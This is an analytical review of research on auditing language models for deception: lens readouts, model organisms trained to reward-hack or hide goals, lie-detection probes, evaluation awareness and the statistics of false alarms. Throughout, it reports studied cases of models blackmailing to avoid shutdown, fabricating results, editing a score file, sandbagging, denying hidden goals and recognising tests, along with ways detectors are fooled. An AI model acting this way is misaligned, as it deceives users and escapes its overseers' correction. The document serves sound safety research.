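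## Audits: from a similarity reading to a claim about intent

Auditors looking for harmful tendencies in a model usually start from a reading rather than an experiment. They see a suspicious word near the top of a Jacobian lens list, or a high score from a deception probe, and have to decide whether the model intends to deceive.

It can be hard to infer a model's intent from a similarity reading. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report the word "fake" in readings from audits of three Claude models. When Sonnet 4.5 was reading a scenario meant to tempt it into blackmail, they took the word as a sign that the model recognised the scenario as artificial. When Opus 4.5 was reading invented search results, they concluded that it suspected a prompt injection. When Opus 4.6 had failed to find a bug in a codebase and was about to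 make one up, they took the word as a sign of the model's own deception. All three interpretations fit the transcripts, but the same word appeared whether a model was noticing a fake or producing one, so the cases were distinguished mostly by the transcripts.

### Two models with planted aims

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lens on two model organisms, so they already knew what there was to find. The first came from MacDiarmid and colleagues' work on reward hacking (getting a high score on a task by cheating its checks). They compared four checkpoints saved at successive stages of its training.

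| Checkpoint | Deception-related words in the readout |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with no training on cheating | essentially none |
| After training on synthetic documents about ways to cheat at coding tasks | many |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat | most |
| After safety training, which only partly removed the misbehaviour | fewer again |

Each checkpoint received 40 ordinary coding prompts. Half asked for a function for the user's own system, and half included a test the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appeared in the lens's top ten at the start of the response. The difference between checkpoints was clearest when they made the response begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. On a request for a credit-card number checker, the baseline's list included "code",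 "request" and "prompt", while the other three checkpoints' lists were full of words like "fraud" and "deliberately". No checkpoint showed the signal on prompts unrelated to coding.

Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to believe that reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, have certain biases, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. The model had learned to exploit these biases and to hide that it was doing so. Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's answers. The words appeared when they asked for a banana bread recipe, asked the model about itself, or asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared in a baseline model without the planted objective, or in the trained model when they used the logit lens instead.

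### Intent or subject matter?

These are good detection results, and the baselines show that the words don't appear in every model at the start of every answer. But the results don't establish that the words stand for an intention, because the trained models differed from their baselines in the text they were trained on as well as in how they were disposed to act.

The checkpoint trained only on documents shows this problem clearly. The deception-related words already appeared there, even though the model had not yet gone through reinforcement learning and so had not been rewarded for cheating. The documents may have taught it to associate coding with trickery, or they may have already given it a disposition to cheat, since a model that reads about AI systems cheating may start to behave like them. The later rise and fall of the signal fits a disposition, but the reinforcement learning also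 gave the model a lot of practice with the subject.

The words appeared on the 20 prompts with no test to cheat on, so they can hardly have represented a plan to cheat a test there. At most they reflected a general readiness to deceive, or a topic the model now associated with coding. The same goes for "reward" and "bias" in a multiplication problem. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model constantly represents its hidden objective alongside its representation of itself. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda calls this result very impressive, but warns that training a model organism can make it always think about the narrow domain it was trained on. He is less impressed by the reward-hacking result, because he suspects that a model so broadly misaligned has a prominent misalignment direction that would be easy to find anyway.

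A better control would be a model with the same knowledge but a different disposition. One could train a copy on documents that describe the same coding tricks but present them as things that AI systems refuse to do. One could also teach another copy all about the reward models' biases and train it to ignore them. If the suspicious words appeared just as often in these copies, they would reflect the subject matter rather than a disposition. A much lower frequency would make the case for a disposition far stronger.

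This step is easy to skip. Gurnee and colleagues describe the readout for the card-number prompt as a representation of deceptive intent. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache write of "otherwise invisible signs of deception and malicious intent", though they specify that they mean models that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

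### Blackmail and the awareness of a test

In the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", along with "fake" and "fictional". Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test. They removed the lens vectors for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from the model's middle layers and ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each.

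Without the change, the model never attempted blackmail, and in 71 per cent of runs it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test. With the change, it mentioned a test in 3 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the other runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so recognising the test was at most part of the reason for its good behaviour.

Nanda objects that the edit may only have stopped the model from saying certain words. A model that writes "this is clearly a test of my ethics" will probably then behave well, because the reasoning it has written influences what it does next. Removing the vector for "test"-like words could prevent that sentence without removing any underlying recognition of a test. He suspects that deleting the words from the output vocabulary would also have sharply reduced how often the model mentioned a test.

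The figures allow a rough check of whether silence about the test is all that matters. In the unchanged condition, about 52 runs didn't mention a test, and none of them led to blackmail. If silence were all that mattered, we would expect blackmail in about 7 per cent of those runs too, and the chance of seeing none in 52 would be about 2 per cent. Nanda makes a similar point without the arithmetic and expects that the edit had some real effect. But runs where the model happens not to mention a test may differ from runs where an edit prevents it from doing so. Banning the 28 words from the output while leaving the activations alone would be a more direct check.

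Gurnee and colleagues also used the lens to score evaluation awareness. The score is the lens's average log-probability for "fictional" and "simulation" minus its average for a hundred unrelated words. They compared it with a natural-language autoencoder (NLA), which is trained to describe activations in sentences. The NLA method flagged 198 of about 94,000 positions in audits of Opus 4.6 as showing unspoken awareness of a test. The lens score separated these from a sample of the rest with an AUROC of 0.853. The score also fell on all eleven sets of test prompts when the researchers rewrote them to look more like real use, though the drop was statistically significant on only eight.

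The rewriting experiment is useful because it doesn't depend on the NLA being right. The AUROC does depend on that, so it measures agreement between two readouts rather than accuracy. Nanda isn't fully convinced by NLAs either, and says a high lens score during an evaluation would moderately raise his probability of unspoken awareness.

### Suggesting a hypothesis or confirming one

Gurnee and colleagues propose the lens as a screening tool for misalignment that training has introduced. A readout takes one matrix multiplication per layer, requires no labelled examples of misbehaviour, and produces readable words. They don't claim that the lens is sufficient. A model might carry out a well-practised harmful behaviour without representing it in words, and some concepts have no single-token name.

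Nanda thinks the lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses and less useful for confirming them. His best example is the case where Opus 4.5 ignored the invented search results and wrote about something else. He says he wouldn't have guessed that it suspected a prompt injection. Once a reader has that idea, they can test it against other evidence. He expects many false positives, though, and wants data on how often they occur.

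Screening also only selects cases for a closer look, so the two views differ mainly on how much the existing results show. A screening tool needs a known false-alarm rate on ordinary models, and two model organisms with one baseline each can't provide it.

Tests with automated auditors leave the same gap. Gurnee and colleagues gave an investigating agent six transcripts from Opus 4.6 and eighteen claims about what the model had represented. The agent could request lens readouts at any position, and a judge scored its answers out of ten. It did about as well as an agent that used NLA descriptions on four transcripts, but scored 6.0 against 9.9 and 4.5 against 10.0 on the other two.

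In the lowest-scoring case, the model had seen a rule that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when a user asked for an odd number. The lens showed "reward", and the agent called its evidence "suggestive but far from conclusive". It lost points for this, but it was arguably the right conclusion to draw from a single ambiguous word. The answer key came from NLA results, which gave the NLA agent an advantage. All six transcripts contained something researchers had already found interesting, so the exercise couldn't measure how often the agent would raise an alarm about an uneventful transcript.

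### Deception probes on unfamiliar lies

Probes have had more testing, with mixed results. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared models prompted to lie with models that lied because of training. For the second group, they made 13 model organisms that reasoned openly about a secret and then denied it. One believed its user was a woman and used feminine grammar when translating into French, but said it had no information about the user's gender.

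The table gives median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | Accuracy, prompted lies | Accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe designed by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe read after asking "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
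| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The first probe's performance fell by more than its AUROC suggests. It still scored a lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but the alarm threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, no longer separated the two. Thresholds can be set incorrectly even without a new kind of lie. When Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had set theirs, the share of lies caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

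Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report much better results, partly on the same organisms. They trained larger probes, some of which read many layers and tokens at once, on 163,016 transcripts. The probes were trained to detect statements that the model believes to be false, because intent is harder to define. On agents secretly instructed to sabotage a task, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7 per cent, compared with 97.7 per cent for the best monitor that read only the agents' visible actions. On eight organisms that denied a hidden goal, the AUROC ranged from 90.4 to 99.7 per cent for five and was 83, 81 and 63 per cent for the other three.

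One comparison in that study is the best evidence so far that a probe can detect more than subject matter. Two organisms gave the same denial of the same goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, and the probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.5 per cent. Because the text was the same, the difference had to come from the models. But the probe detected a false statement, not a purpose behind it. The activations may not have been essential either, since a simple score based on how likely each organism was to admit lying had about the same median AUROC as the probe across the eight.

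An auditor who tests a model in only one setting can miss almost all of its false denials. One organism steered enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and denied doing so, but behaved normally with free users. The probe caught 94 per cent of its false denials, at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, when its instructions said that the user was an enterprise customer, but only 2 per cent when they said that the user was on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not believe that it has the goal.

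### What sets off a deception probe

Some lie-detection probes have learned a property that merely accompanied lying in their training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples that separate lying from such properties. In one test, a model had to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. A probe that had learned to detect disobedience would flag the true answer as a lie. A second test made the false answer more likely than the true one, and a third gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe passed them all, so the earlier failures seem to come from the training examples rather than from linear probes as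 such.

False statements can also be innocent. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes on honest examples that contained false or deceptive sentences, such as open sarcasm, an actor's rehearsal and a translation. The probes often wrongly flagged these examples as deceptive.

*AgentDecept* (2026) applied a probe to the activations of one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, while that model processed records of what agents running on another model, Gemini, had done. The probe identified falsified work with an AUROC of 0.979, which is useful for reviewing transcripts. But it had no access to Gemini's activations, so it can only have detected what GLM represented about the text. A probe can therefore reach a very high AUROC without any information about the internal state of the model that misbehaved.

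A probe built for one setting may be useless in another. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the system prompt explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in their performance, much more than the choice of layer. It recommends matching a probe to a particular kind of deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that using a probe on data unlike its training data could produce too many false alarms to be practical.

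### Why nobody has a good answer key

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that such examples don't yet exist for strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve something.

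One difficulty is telling strategy from reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators, but it doesn't need a theory about what they believe. A poker player who bluffs needs a theory about what the opponent believes, and would stop bluffing if the opponent could see the cards. The models that Hubinger and colleagues trained to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024 might be doing either. To find out, one would have to change what the model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were acting strategically.

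Role-play can be mistaken for deception. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the president. The model's reply included stage directions, such as snapping to attention, so it may have been writing fiction rather than trying to deceive anyone. Prompts can also change what a model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, they found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise, so its false answers about its identity may have been sincere.

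Researchers must decide whose belief counts before they can agree on the correct label for such cases. von Klinski and colleagues measure lies against what the default assistant would say, so for them a conspiracy theorist persona lies when it denies the moon landing. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona may have said what it believed was true. Both choices are reasonable, but whether an alarm is correct could depend on which one researchers use.

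Training a model to lie only partly solves the problem, because the model may come to believe the false statement or may produce it as a habit. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. They checked their own organisms by reading the models' written reasoning. A judge that read the same reasoning then achieved the best balanced accuracy, 0.82, which they acknowledge is partly an artefact. Showing that a model secretly believes something already requires some way of detecting lies, so even with better data, researchers can only test detectors on lies that can already be caught by another method.

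The same uncertainty affects how people explain a detector's failures. The detector's AUROC was only 63 per cent on the organism trained to do badly at maths on purpose, but it rose to 93 per cent once the conversation contained an example. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the organism may not have believed it had this goal until then. They give other evidence for this, and they may be right. But if researchers always said the label was wrong when a probe missed a lie, no result could count against the probe.

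### How often an alarm is right

Suppose we had a detector with a reliable answer key behind it. It catches 90 per cent of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. If one conversation in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 conversations would give these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deceptive conversations | 90 | 10 |
| 99,900 honest conversations | 4,995 | 94,905 |

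Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms, or 1.8 per cent, are right. The detector is good, but honest conversations are so common that the 5 per cent it wrongly flags far outnumber the deceptive ones. For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09 per cent while the detector still caught 90 per cent of the lies.

You can't tell from AUROC whether this is possible, because it averages over all thresholds, including impractical ones. The *AgentDecept* probe, which had an AUROC of 0.979, caught 56.8 per cent of the bad runs when 2 per cent of neutral turns set it off, but only 18.9 per cent when 1 per cent did. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and an agent may take many turns. If errors were independent, a harmless 50-turn run would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm at the stricter threshold.

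The evaluation-awareness score would have the same problem. If scores at the 198 flagged positions and at the other positions were normally distributed with equal spread, then with an AUROC of 0.853, a threshold that included half of the flagged positions would also include about 6,500 of the others.

### Opening an investigation

A weak detector can still be useful for choosing which conversations to review. A reviewer who reads only the 5,085 flagged conversations will find 90 of the 100 deceptive ones, about 18 times as many per conversation read as someone reading at random. If each false alarm takes only a few minutes to check, the detector is worth using. At this stage it hardly matters whether it responds to intent, falsehood or talk of fraud, as long as it flags deceptive conversations often enough. Cooney and colleagues call this the "weak hope" for lie detectors, and they think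 it remains plausible.

Gupta and colleagues also accept modest evidence here. They consider observed behaviour enough to justify monitoring and follow-up, and say the right threshold depends on how harmful a false alarm would be compared with a miss. Someone worried about catastrophe could reasonably investigate on very weak evidence, but the report of the investigation should still describe that evidence as weak.

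### Making a finding about one incident

A finding that a model deceived someone on a particular occasion needs more evidence, because people may retrain or withdraw the model over it. A second detector can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. In the example, if the second detector had the same accuracy, both would flag 81 deceptive conversations and about 250 honest ones, so about a quarter of the conversations flagged by both would be deceptive. But two probes trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, such as flagging a sarcastic joke, and the second would then add almost no evidence.

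The starting probability is also different once something has visibly gone wrong. In one audit that Gurnee and colleagues describe, Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained it. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Suppose that half of such incidents involve an intention to mislead. If a detector catches 90 per cent of these and flags 5 per cent of the rest, about 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. However, innocent incidents also involve false numbers and talk of scores, so they are much more likely to set off the detector than ordinary conversations. If it flagged 40 per cent of them, only 69 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

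The transcript already shows that the model falsified the file, but not why. The most useful evidence about the reason comes from varying the situation. An investigator could state explicitly that editing the file is forbidden, which should stop a model that had misunderstood the task. The investigator could also tell the model that the user will recompute the score and so can't be fooled, which should make a model that was trying to mislead the user change its approach. Gupta and colleagues cite an incident where this kind of work changed the conclusion. Some models had sabotaged their shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation, but a follow-up study traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

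### Declaring a model free of a disposition

The hardest claim to support is that a model has no tendency to deceive. Suppose auditors run 3,000 varied conversations through the same detector, investigate every alarm and find no real deception. Since the detector misses a tenth of cases, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one conversation in 900 is deceptive. A model that has a million conversations a day could still deceive people in up to about 1,100 of them.

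Even that limit applies only to conversations like the ones they tested. The organism that favoured a cloud company would have passed any number of tests on the free tier. Auditors can't sample conditions they haven't thought of, and if a model can recognise tests, the most important untested condition may be when it doesn't detect one. A clean lens readout doesn't make up for the missing tests, for the reasons Gurnee and colleagues give against relying on the lens alone.

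For safety cases that have to hold up in new circumstances, Gupta and colleagues therefore ask for causal evidence about why a model behaves as it does, with tests of alternative explanations. Cooney and colleagues suggest that a detector would also have to keep working against a team that trains models to evade it, which their own study didn't test. They say a safety case might need to show, for example, a probability of at least 95 per cent that a model does not believe it has a certain goal, and they conclude that current lie detectors are well short of supporting such a claim.
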